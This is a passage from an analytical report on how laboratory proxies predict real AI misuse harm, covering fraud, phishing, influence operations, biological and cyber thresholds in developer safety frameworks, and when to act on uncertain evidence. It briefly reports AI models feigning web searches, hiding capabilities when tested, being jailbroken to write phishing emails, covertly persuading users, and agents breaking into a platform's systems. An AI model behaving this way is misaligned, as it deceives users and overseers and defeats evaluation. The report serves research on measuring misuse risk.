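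The scoring also leaves out scale. Suppose a human fraudster can hold ten romantic conversations at a time and 2% of them lead to a payment, for an average of 0.2 victims. A model that holds 1,000 conversations and succeeds in 0.5% of them defrauds five people, 25 times as many, even though its success rate is a quarter of the human's. Mai and colleagues conclude that the risk from text models is currently relatively small, but their tasks measured the quality of assistance, not how many victims a fraudster could handle.

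The study covered only text, so it also gives no estimate for frauds like the Arup theft, which relied on video. Nobody received the study's messages, so even for text fraud the results go no further than the second link of the chain.

### What a click rate measures

Phishing experiments send emails to real people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 101 participants divided into four groups. Of those who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for personalised emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for emails that the AI produced with a person's help.

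With about 25 people in each group, a rate near 54% could be off by roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. The experiment is good evidence that the tailored emails worked better than the generic ones, but it cannot show that AI matches an expert. It also does not separate the effect of using AI from that of personalising the message.

The rate was much lower in a study of older adults. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) got chatbots to write phishing emails and tested some on 108 volunteers, 11% of whom fell for one. The two studies used different emails as well as different people, so the lower rate does not show that older people are harder to deceive.

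The share of employees who click on a phishing email depends heavily on its message. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked on a request to update a password, but almost 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy, a 17-fold difference within the same workforce.

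Recruitment and consent affect the rate too. People who volunteer for a study may be more trusting than those who decline, or may open unfamiliar emails because they expect them from the researchers. If the consent form mentions phishing, they may instead become suspicious. Employees usually don't know when a simulated attack will arrive, so their reactions are more natural, but many have had security training and use a work account that filters their mail. Applying a rate from one setting to the other would require an adjustment that neither kind of study measures.

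A click is also several steps from a loss. In an invented example, researchers make sure that 1,000 people receive and read their email, and 500 click. A criminal sends the same email to 1,000 people, but filters block 800 copies and half the remaining recipients ignore theirs. Half of the other 100 click, a fifth of those 50 enter a password, and a tenth of the 10 stolen passwords lead to a theft, so the criminal gets 50 clicks and one loss. A better email might double the clicks without doubling the losses, since people who are fooled only by an excellent email may be more careful at the next step.

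More clicks can even be bad for a fraudster. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails so that only the most susceptible people respond. Suppose an implausible email brings ten replies and five payments, while a convincing one brings 100 replies and eight payments. A scammer with time for only ten conversations would expect five payments from the first email and fewer than one from the second. If a model can handle all 100 conversations as well as the scammer would, the convincing email becomes more profitable.

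## What records of actual misuse can confirm

None of the fraud tests continued until a victim lost money. Finding out whether they predict losses would require comparing their results with records of real crimes, and the same is true of the other proxies. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) use such records in the last stage of a three-stage method for judging how likely a particular misuse is. They consider whether a system could serve the purpose (plausibility), how well it does so compared with other tools (performance), and whether people use it that way (observed use). Laboratory proxies cover the first two stages.

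Observed use can contradict what the earlier stages suggest. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, that did not happen, and the threat came instead from criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

Records of misuse can show what people misuse a system for, who they are and how often they do it. Predicting harm depends heavily on how often misuse happens, which is the hardest of the three to measure because people who misuse a system try not to leave a record. The cases investigators miss may also differ from the ones they find, so a large collection of known cases can be just as misleading as a small one.

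### What fraud victims report

Victims of online crime in the US can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints related to AI. It lists 22,364 of these, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The shares below are the AI-related figures for several crimes divided by the totals.

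| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

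A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI, so the figures mostly reflect what victims noticed. An accountant who pays a false invoice usually can't tell whether a model wrote the email that came with it. That probably explains why AI seems rare in phishing and business email compromise (impersonating a company's staff or suppliers to obtain payments), even though a language model could write every message involved.

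The definition can also include cases in which the criminals never used AI. For example, someone who loses money on a fake "AI trading" scheme may mention AI in the complaint. The overall count is probably too low, but the figure for investment fraud, which accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, could be inflated.

The FBI notes that investment scams as a whole cost more than $8 billion and takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the total doesn't show it, because it could be just as large if AI had played no part in the scams that victims didn't link to AI.

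Each complaint has only one crime type, so the AI-related complaints listed by type should add up to the stated total, but they come to 13,496, about 60% of it. Without figures for earlier years, we can't compare a trend with the release of new models. A single case can also distort the loss figures. Losses from business email compromise involving AI were $30 million in 2025, so one more theft the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled them.

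beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an attempt by the Consumer Federation of America to correct for victims who never complain. The federation's estimate of total losses is about 7.1 times the FBI's, and its figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is about 7.1 times the FBI's too. Using one multiplier for both assumes that victims report AI fraud as often as other fraud. It also does nothing about people who did complain but had no idea that AI was involved.

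These data can't show whether the fraud tests by Mai and colleagues ranked the right dangers highest. Of the three crimes tested, romance fraud has the most AI-related complaints, and business email compromise has the largest AI-related losses. Both rankings depend on how easily victims can recognise AI.

### What developers see

AI companies can read what a criminal or propagandist typed, but they usually can't see what happened to the target. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. One developer therefore sees only part of an operation, and it can't see how people use models they have downloaded.

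Developers' threat reports are most informative about what people want from a model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. According to the full *June 2026 Threat Report*, the accounts' users asked ChatGPT for social media posts, but also for code to automate logins, help extracting usernames and formatting worksheets, and edits to their work reports. A persuasion survey would not measure the value of this clerical help, which may let the same staff run more accounts.

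Companies' misuse reports don't reliably show how common misuse is. A rise in reported cases may come from more misuse or from more investigators. Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024 that no third party verified whether companies would catch particular misuses. The count is almost certainly too low, and it probably leaves out the most careful operators. Each company finds campaigns through their use of its own model, so every campaign it reports used AI, and the reports can't show what share of all campaigns do.

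### How far influence campaigns spread

To compare campaigns, investigators use a scale devised by Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the research company Graphika. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts influence operations into six categories:

1. The campaign stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
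3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Investigators can apply the Breakout Scale quickly because it uses visible evidence. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale does not require measuring changes in targets' behaviour. It therefore mainly covers reaching a target, the fourth link in the chain from attempt to harm. Persuasion surveys leave this link out. The top category is an exception, since a post calling for violence belongs there even if hardly anyone sees it.

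OpenAI found no evidence that an operation it calls "Tech and Tariffs" had spread beyond one platform, so it put the operation in Category One. A more elaborate Russian campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that this campaign appears to have reached fairly small audiences.

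In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first time it had given that rating. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names, but that count doesn't show how many people read them.

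The Category Five rating describes how far the whole campaign spread. There is no version of the campaign without AI to compare it with, so the rating can't confirm that AI makes propaganda more effective. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. They did use it to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. But much of what their false research centre published appeared to be original work by local employees, who didn't know they were working for Russians.

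Some of the evidence that influence campaigns succeed also comes from the people running them. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes how the Russians used the chatbot to update their bosses. People reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate, so their claims need to be checked against what news outlets published.

A campaign with a low score can still do harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns meant to go viral but not for those that build relationships or settle into a community. Its example is a commercial service, reported by Anthropic in April 2025, that used Claude to run false social media personas for clients. A persona that slowly earns the trust of 50 local activists could stay in Category One however much it influenced them.

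*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) came closer to isolating what AI adds to a real campaign. It compared a propaganda site's output before and after the site, which had ties to Russia, began using generative AI. The site published more after the change and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. A laboratory comparison of individual articles would therefore have missed the benefit of AI to the site, which was the increase in volume. However, other changes at the site could have contributed to the extra output, and publishing more doesn't guarantee more readers.

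### Incident databases and elections

Incident databases collect individual cases, usually from news coverage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reviewed 78 pieces of AI-made political content from elections in 2024, collected by the magazine WIRED. Their review, as summarised in Libertarian Guide's *AI Isn’t Destabilizing Elections*, suggests that fears of AI destabilising elections may be overblown.

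A database of AI misuse can include a fake only if someone recognises it as AI-made, which makes the database hard to use for checking detection tests. In an invented example, journalists recognise 80% of crude fakes and 10% of good ones. One year brings 100 crude fakes and 20 good ones, and the database records 82. The next year brings 40 crude fakes and 200 good ones, and it records 52. Recorded cases have fallen by more than a third even though the number of fakes has doubled. Greater press interest in AI could also increase recorded cases without any rise in fakes.

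Counts of fakes also leave out real material that people dismiss as fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris must be fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The crowd was real, and the plane was angled away from it. A database of deepfakes would not include this case.

Researchers review whole elections to judge whether AI changed the result. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted in *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), knew of no election that deepfakes had decided. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) go further and argue that the predicted harm was always unlikely. They reason that AI-made misinformation can matter only if people see it, and people have limited attention. People who want false stories can already find plenty. A false caption or a plain lie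 often works well enough, and a better fake doesn't make an unknown source more trustworthy.

They support this with field evidence on persuasion. One campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and had only small effects on turnout. In another experiment, removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on their turnout or their views of the candidates.

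The argument from research on reach and persuasion is stronger than the election record alone, because it gives a reason to expect small effects even where they can't be observed. Nobody can rerun an election without AI, and polls are too imprecise to detect a half-point shift. The absence of an obvious effect in 2024 therefore rules out a large effect but not a small change in a close race.

Whether an election result changed is a narrow test of harm. A fake sexual image of a candidate can hurt her without changing the result, and false claims that real evidence is fake can weaken trust. Simon and Altay accept that AI may erode trust in democratic processes, but think voter disenfranchisement and attacks on election officials deserve more attention.

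The other reply is that people's habits have changed. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news. By August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to find or create election information, according to *How AI is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Reaching an audience is less of a problem when voters start the conversation themselves. Anthropic's figures for the midterms show how often voters did so with Claude, but not whether the answers changed any votes. In a trial by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks and barely changed opinions. That result supports Simon and Altay, though the trial did not test voters who had no view of their own.

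### When there is nothing to record

For the worst harms, the record is empty. How reassuring that is depends on how many chances the event has had to happen. If it has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest probability still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

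By the rule of three, when *n* is large, a random sample of *n* conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in 3/*n* of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 conversations, enough to have that chance of including a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

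There are far fewer trials for catastrophes. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and about four years have passed without a known AI-assisted biological attack that killed large numbers of people. If each year is one trial, the 95% upper limit on the chance of such an attack is 53% a year (using the exact formula, since 3/*n* is inaccurate with so few trials). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without an attack.

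A clean record also does little to settle disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 99% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 89% if it is 3%. Four such years therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1.

Even these calculations overstate what the record can show, because they treat all four years as alike. The models of 2022 could do much less than today's, so the absence of events in 2023 is weak evidence about 2027. Goldstein and Sastry call this the problem of projection. The formula also assumes that investigators recognise every event. If they recognise only half, the upper limit roughly doubles, to 6/*n*. This correction matters most for failed attempts that look like accidents, since investigators are unlikely to miss an attack that kills thousands.

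Counting attempts would give more trials than counting years, but nobody knows how many attempts there have been. Aviation and healthcare databases deal with rare disasters partly by recording near misses and events that did no harm. Developers and police could likewise record the attempts they stop. Near misses would accumulate faster than catastrophes, but they are also a proxy, and a rise in their number could mean either more attempts or better detection.

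### Checking a forecast after release

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the best example of testing a prediction against later records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers had a new model continue its predecessor's conversations with real users before release. An AI grader counted the bad replies to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at these results.

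The comparison with an older method covered 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. The older method, which used challenging prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7, about as many as guessing would get. With so few cases, the simulation's true success rate could be as low as 64%.

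The results are less impressive when compared with simply assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate on average. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot, but nobody knows before a release which those will be. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they may be able to fix.

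A more basic problem is that simulations can miss rare failures. The paper gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. By the rule of three, a 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations.

The forecasts cover only what the model wrote, not harm to people, so a reply that helps a fraudster counts the same whether he ignores it or uses it to steal someone's savings. The data excluded business customers, temporary chats, people who don't let OpenAI use their data, and software that connects to the models directly. Someone planning a crime has good reason to choose one of these routes. A more capable model may also attract criminals who had no use for its predecessor, and their requests would not appear in the old conversations.

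Outside researchers have an even harder task because they lack the companies' data. Sheahan and Carroll tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The method predicted many ordinary failures fairly well, but its errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most connected with agents. The spies in the 2025 campaign used Claude as an agent.

Fraud is the most practical place to start a comparable test for misuse, because the FBI receives nearly 25,000 complaints about business email compromise each year. The test could work as follows:

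1. Before a release, the developer publishes a forecast of how the share of these frauds that involve AI, and the losses from them, will change.
2. Investigators take a random sample of complaints and look for AI use in account records and seized devices, without relying on what victims noticed.
3. After the release, they examine a new sample in the same way.
4. Developers disclose how much people used each model and how its safeguards changed.
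5. Researchers compare the forecast with the result, and with the simple prediction that nothing would change.

A sample of 500 complaints would be enough to detect a rise in AI use from 20% to 30%. The second step is harder because many fraudsters work abroad and police never identify them. Solved cases may involve clumsier criminals, who may use AI differently. One release would also provide only one comparison, whereas the breast cancer researchers had 12 trials.

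## Which proxies can support which policy decisions

Developers and governments have to act before anyone can run such a comparison. They already use laboratory proxies to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to turn on. Lawmakers must also decide when to require labels on synthetic media or ban an application. In September 2026, Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rules behind such decisions began as voluntary company policies, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and for the EU's AI Act.

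### Biological and cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead pairs each threshold with the protections the company plans for itself and recommends to the industry. Google DeepMind's framework has "critical" levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" level for biological and similar weapons that could do significant but not severe harm (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

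| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. Critical: help for experts in making highly dangerous new ones, or doing the whole job without people | High: automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or removing other bottlenecks. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or running novel attacks from a goal alone | Not tracked since April 2025 |
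| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | No threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm | Exploratory threshold |

These thresholds describe what people could do with a model in the world, and no test measures that directly. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its automated tests measure "proxies that approximate whether a capability threshold has been crossed". For each test, the company sets a score in advance that would indicate a possible crossing. If a model stays below those scores, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that it has not reached the threshold. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a wet-laboratory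 study.

Anthropic does not fix its tests in advance because, according to its policy, it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. This avoids tying a decision to a benchmark that may be out of date within months, but it also leaves more room to explain away an unwelcome result. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

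The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons allows a comparison with the best models of 2023. Active Site's novice trial blocked AI tools for its control group, so it fits Google DeepMind's baseline fairly well. The planning trial of Reflection's Beam model compared Beam with a rival model. A model could show no added help in that kind of comparison and still provide a great deal of help by Google DeepMind's measure.

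An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague. It also objected to the threshold's emphasis on automation, since AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it could replace them. Five months after OpenAI published the framework, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that partly fit this description, since people still directed Claude's work.

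### Why one company dropped persuasion and another added it

OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025. Under the revised framework, it tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
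- The outcome was not possible with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria but does not explain which ones it fails. It handles the risk in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

Later evidence gives some support to this decision. In petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found almost no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, so attitude surveys may fail the measurement criterion. But the decision depends largely on the severity criterion, which excludes harms that are serious but not catastrophic. For example, a chatbot that tipped a close election would not obviously cause thousands of deaths, and the damage would be hard to estimate in money.

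Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which lists manipulation under misuse, beside cyberattacks and weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings. Because the definition includes behaviour, a survey of opinions cannot establish that a model has reached it. Neither the petition experiments nor the trial by Velez and colleagues would establish this either. The petition experiments recorded behaviour, but signing a petition is hardly a high-stakes act, and the covert chatbot in the trial barely changed opinions.

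Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for weapons and cyberattacks but none for manipulation. It is harder to decide how to respond to a danger than to measure it, especially when the skill involved, such as persuasion, also helps a model explain a tax form or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory.

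European rules leave less room for such differences. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also define risk levels by what a model can do. The code therefore gives persuasion tests a formal role, although they are less closely linked to harm than cyberattack tests are.

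### Labels and bans

The AI Act has two main labelling duties for synthetic media. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and those who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Content is a deepfake under the Act only if it would falsely appear authentic.

Detection tests are relevant to this definition because they show whether people take a fake for real. They can't show whether a label would help, so experiments with warnings are better evidence on that question. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, a specific warning removed most of a deepfake's effect on judgments of guilt but left more than a third of it. Lawmakers should therefore expect labels to reduce harm but not eliminate it. Dishonest makers will also leave labels off, and viewers who grow used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more. Machine-readable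 marks need a separate test of whether they survive compression, cropping and being filmed from a screen.

Removing content automatically requires much stronger evidence. When fakes are rare, even a good detector's alarms are mostly false, so it may be suited to choosing items for a person to review, but not to deleting them.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which applies from December 2, 2026, covers apps that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. These images harm the person shown even if every viewer knows they are fake, so studies of whether people can recognise them as fake have little bearing on the case for the ban. That case rests on victims' accounts and on surveys of how common the abuse is. To enforce the ban, a regulator needs to know what an app produces, and can find out by testing it.

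### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A test is good for ruling danger out if dangerous models almost never do badly on it, and good for ruling danger in if harmless models almost never do well on it. A test is often good for one of these purposes and poor for the other.

Suppose that 10 of 100 models could help a novice make a pathogen. All 10 pass a written biology test, because good advice requires the knowledge tested, but so do 60 of the 90 harmless models. None of the 30 models that fail is dangerous, so failing is strong evidence that a model is harmless. Of the 70 that pass, only 10 are dangerous, so passing raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 14%. Now suppose models improve until all 100 pass, and the same 10 are dangerous. The questions are still sound, but passing no longer raises the probability above 10%.

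Something similar happened to the real tests once models outscored the experts. Even before that, a low score was reassuring only if the testers had drawn out the model's full abilities. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that a motivated user with time and better tools may get more from a model than a standard test does. Models may also recognise a test and hide what they can do. In a 2024 review, still published with its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the resulting risk was low. OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating its models by testing versions that almost never refuse, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what they can do.

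Wet-laboratory trials, by contrast, can provide stronger evidence of risk than of safety. If novices with a model had completed the core tasks far more often than the control group, that would have been strong evidence that the model could help with laboratory work. The null result is weaker evidence of safety, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. SecureBio warns that people may read such a result as showing no risk, when the right reading is that the design can't detect the risk.

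In 2026, OpenAI began taking precautions with GPT-6 Astra once its tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, without waiting for confirmation. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model on September 3 with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

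The confirmation needed different evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

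When a model finds an unknown flaw in real software, it directly demonstrates the ability to do so. The finding is still a proxy for harm, since a criminal would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and use the flaw against someone. The rating also took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the examples OpenAI published cover only a few.

### What a mistake costs

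How strong the evidence has to be depends on the cost of each possible mistake. A false alarm means restricting a model that was harmless, and a missed danger means leaving a harmful one unrestricted. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed danger and *p* the probability that the danger is real. If a restriction would prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when:

*p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)*

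In this invented example, the evidence puts the probability of danger at 1% in both cases, and the restriction costs the same.

| | Catastrophic harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of a missed danger | $100 billion | $200 million |
| Restrict if the probability is above | 0.05% | 20% |
| Expected loss from not restricting | $1 billion | $2 million |
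| Expected loss from restricting | $49.5 million | $49.5 million |

The same 1% justifies safeguards against the catastrophe but not a restriction to prevent the mild harm. The safeguards would still be justified if they stopped only a tenth of the catastrophic harm, since the cut-off would then be 0.5%.

A trial may not change either decision. Suppose a trial has a 36% chance of detecting a dangerous model, the same as the novice trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 5% chance of flagging a harmless one. A null result lowers the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.7%, far above the cut-off for the catastrophe. A positive result raises it to about 7%, well below the cut-off for the mild harm. A null result would justify dropping the safeguards against the catastrophe only if the trial missed fewer than 5% of dangerous models. A positive result would justify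 the mild restriction only if the trial had a lower false-alarm rate, because at 5% even a trial that never missed a dangerous model would raise the probability only to 17%.

The formula can justify almost anything if the assumed loss, *M*, is large enough. With a loss of $100 trillion, a one-in-a-million probability is enough to justify the $50 million restriction. The formula is useful only if the probability comes from evidence and it includes all the costs of acting.

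Those drawbacks can be substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks because of the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which agents broke into the systems of the platform Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Safeguards also stop some people from using a model to protect themselves. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged limiting Astra would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix weaknesses in their systems.

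In cybersecurity, a false alarm can itself lead to successful attacks by blocking defensive work. If the blocked work in the example were worth $5 billion, the cut-off for the catastrophic case would rise from 0.05% to 4.8%, and a 1% probability would no longer meet it. This is a good argument for giving trusted defenders wider access, as OpenAI plans to do, instead of choosing between full release and none. Biology has a similar problem when a model refuses ordinary scientific questions.

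### How much evidence to wait for

Some critics want more realistic trials before anyone relies on the results. They argue, in SecureBio's summary, that benchmarks don't measure the obstacles that stop real attackers, so only studies in real laboratories can show whether AI raises the risk. Better measurement could also make rules less burdensome. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for quantitative risk assessment that would reduce the need for large safety margins.

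SecureBio replies that the critics demand a quality of evidence that the field can't afford at the pace of new releases. It ranks the evidence on biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest:

1. Theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from past attempts to make biological weapons.
2. Tests of a model on a computer.
3. Studies of whether people do better at real laboratory work with AI.
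4. Actual attacks or near misses that involved AI.

Policymakers who wait for top-tier evidence would have to wait until harm has occurred, and even then the evidence might be inconclusive. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without AI, so investigators would struggle to show that AI made the difference.

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, wants better trials and earlier safeguards. In his post for METR, he proposes trials about every six months, alongside the benchmarks that developers can run for each release. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned launch, which is too little time for a trial with people in a laboratory.

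He regards staff as a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Two such trials a year would cost about $3.8 million, which companies could share or governments could pay. SecureBio sees a larger cost difference between trials and benchmarks. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it expects large trials perhaps once a year.

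Running trials more often would not by itself make them precise enough. Because the control group works without AI, researchers could combine control groups from successive trials if they recruited similar people and kept the tasks the same. Four trials would give about 300 control participants, but each new model would still be tested with only about 77 people. At the success rates seen in 2025, the 95% interval would run from the observed ratio divided by 2.8 to the observed ratio multiplied by 2.8, a modest improvement on the factor of 3.6 in the original trial.

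Regular trials would be more valuable as a check on cheaper tests. SecureBio suggests using records of where participants went wrong to find benchmark tasks that predict success in the laboratory. It calls these tasks "correlates of uplift", and developers could run them on every new model. Checking that the tasks predict laboratory success would take several trials, as it does for surrogate endpoints in medicine. At two trials a year, matching the 12 trials in the breast cancer analysis would take six years. Testing several models in each trial, with enough participants for each, would be faster.

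A positive trial result also stays relevant for longer than a null result. If one model clearly helps novices, its successors probably will too, as a reader of SecureBio's post pointed out, and attention should move to whether the safeguards hold. A null result applies only to the models in the trial and is weak evidence about their successors.

Righetti's proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds a danger in a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so the evidence has to come before its release. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, misuse of a model on a company's servers is a lower-stakes problem because small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse. That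 is reasonable for fraud and many cyberattacks, but less reassuring for a pathogen, since the first successful attack could be very large.

He also distinguishes when a company should develop safeguards from when it must rely on them. The classifiers that block hazardous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waited for a positive trial before starting would have nothing ready when it needed protection. Using safeguards early also lets developers find and correct cases where the safeguards block harmless questions. In the decision example, this reduces the harm from a false alarm, so weaker evidence can justify keeping the safeguards on.

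For catastrophic misuse, the case for acting before trial results are available is stronger than the case for waiting, provided that the safeguards impose a small burden compared with the harm and the company can relax them later. For milder harms, a government that wants to restrict a widely used application should first look for evidence from outside the laboratory. For example, a laboratory finding that political chatbots shift survey answers would justify a field trial but would not be enough to justify a ban.

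### Matching each proxy to a decision

The second column of this table refers to the chain from attempt to harm.

| Proxy | Link it measures | Best field check | Likely direction of error | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
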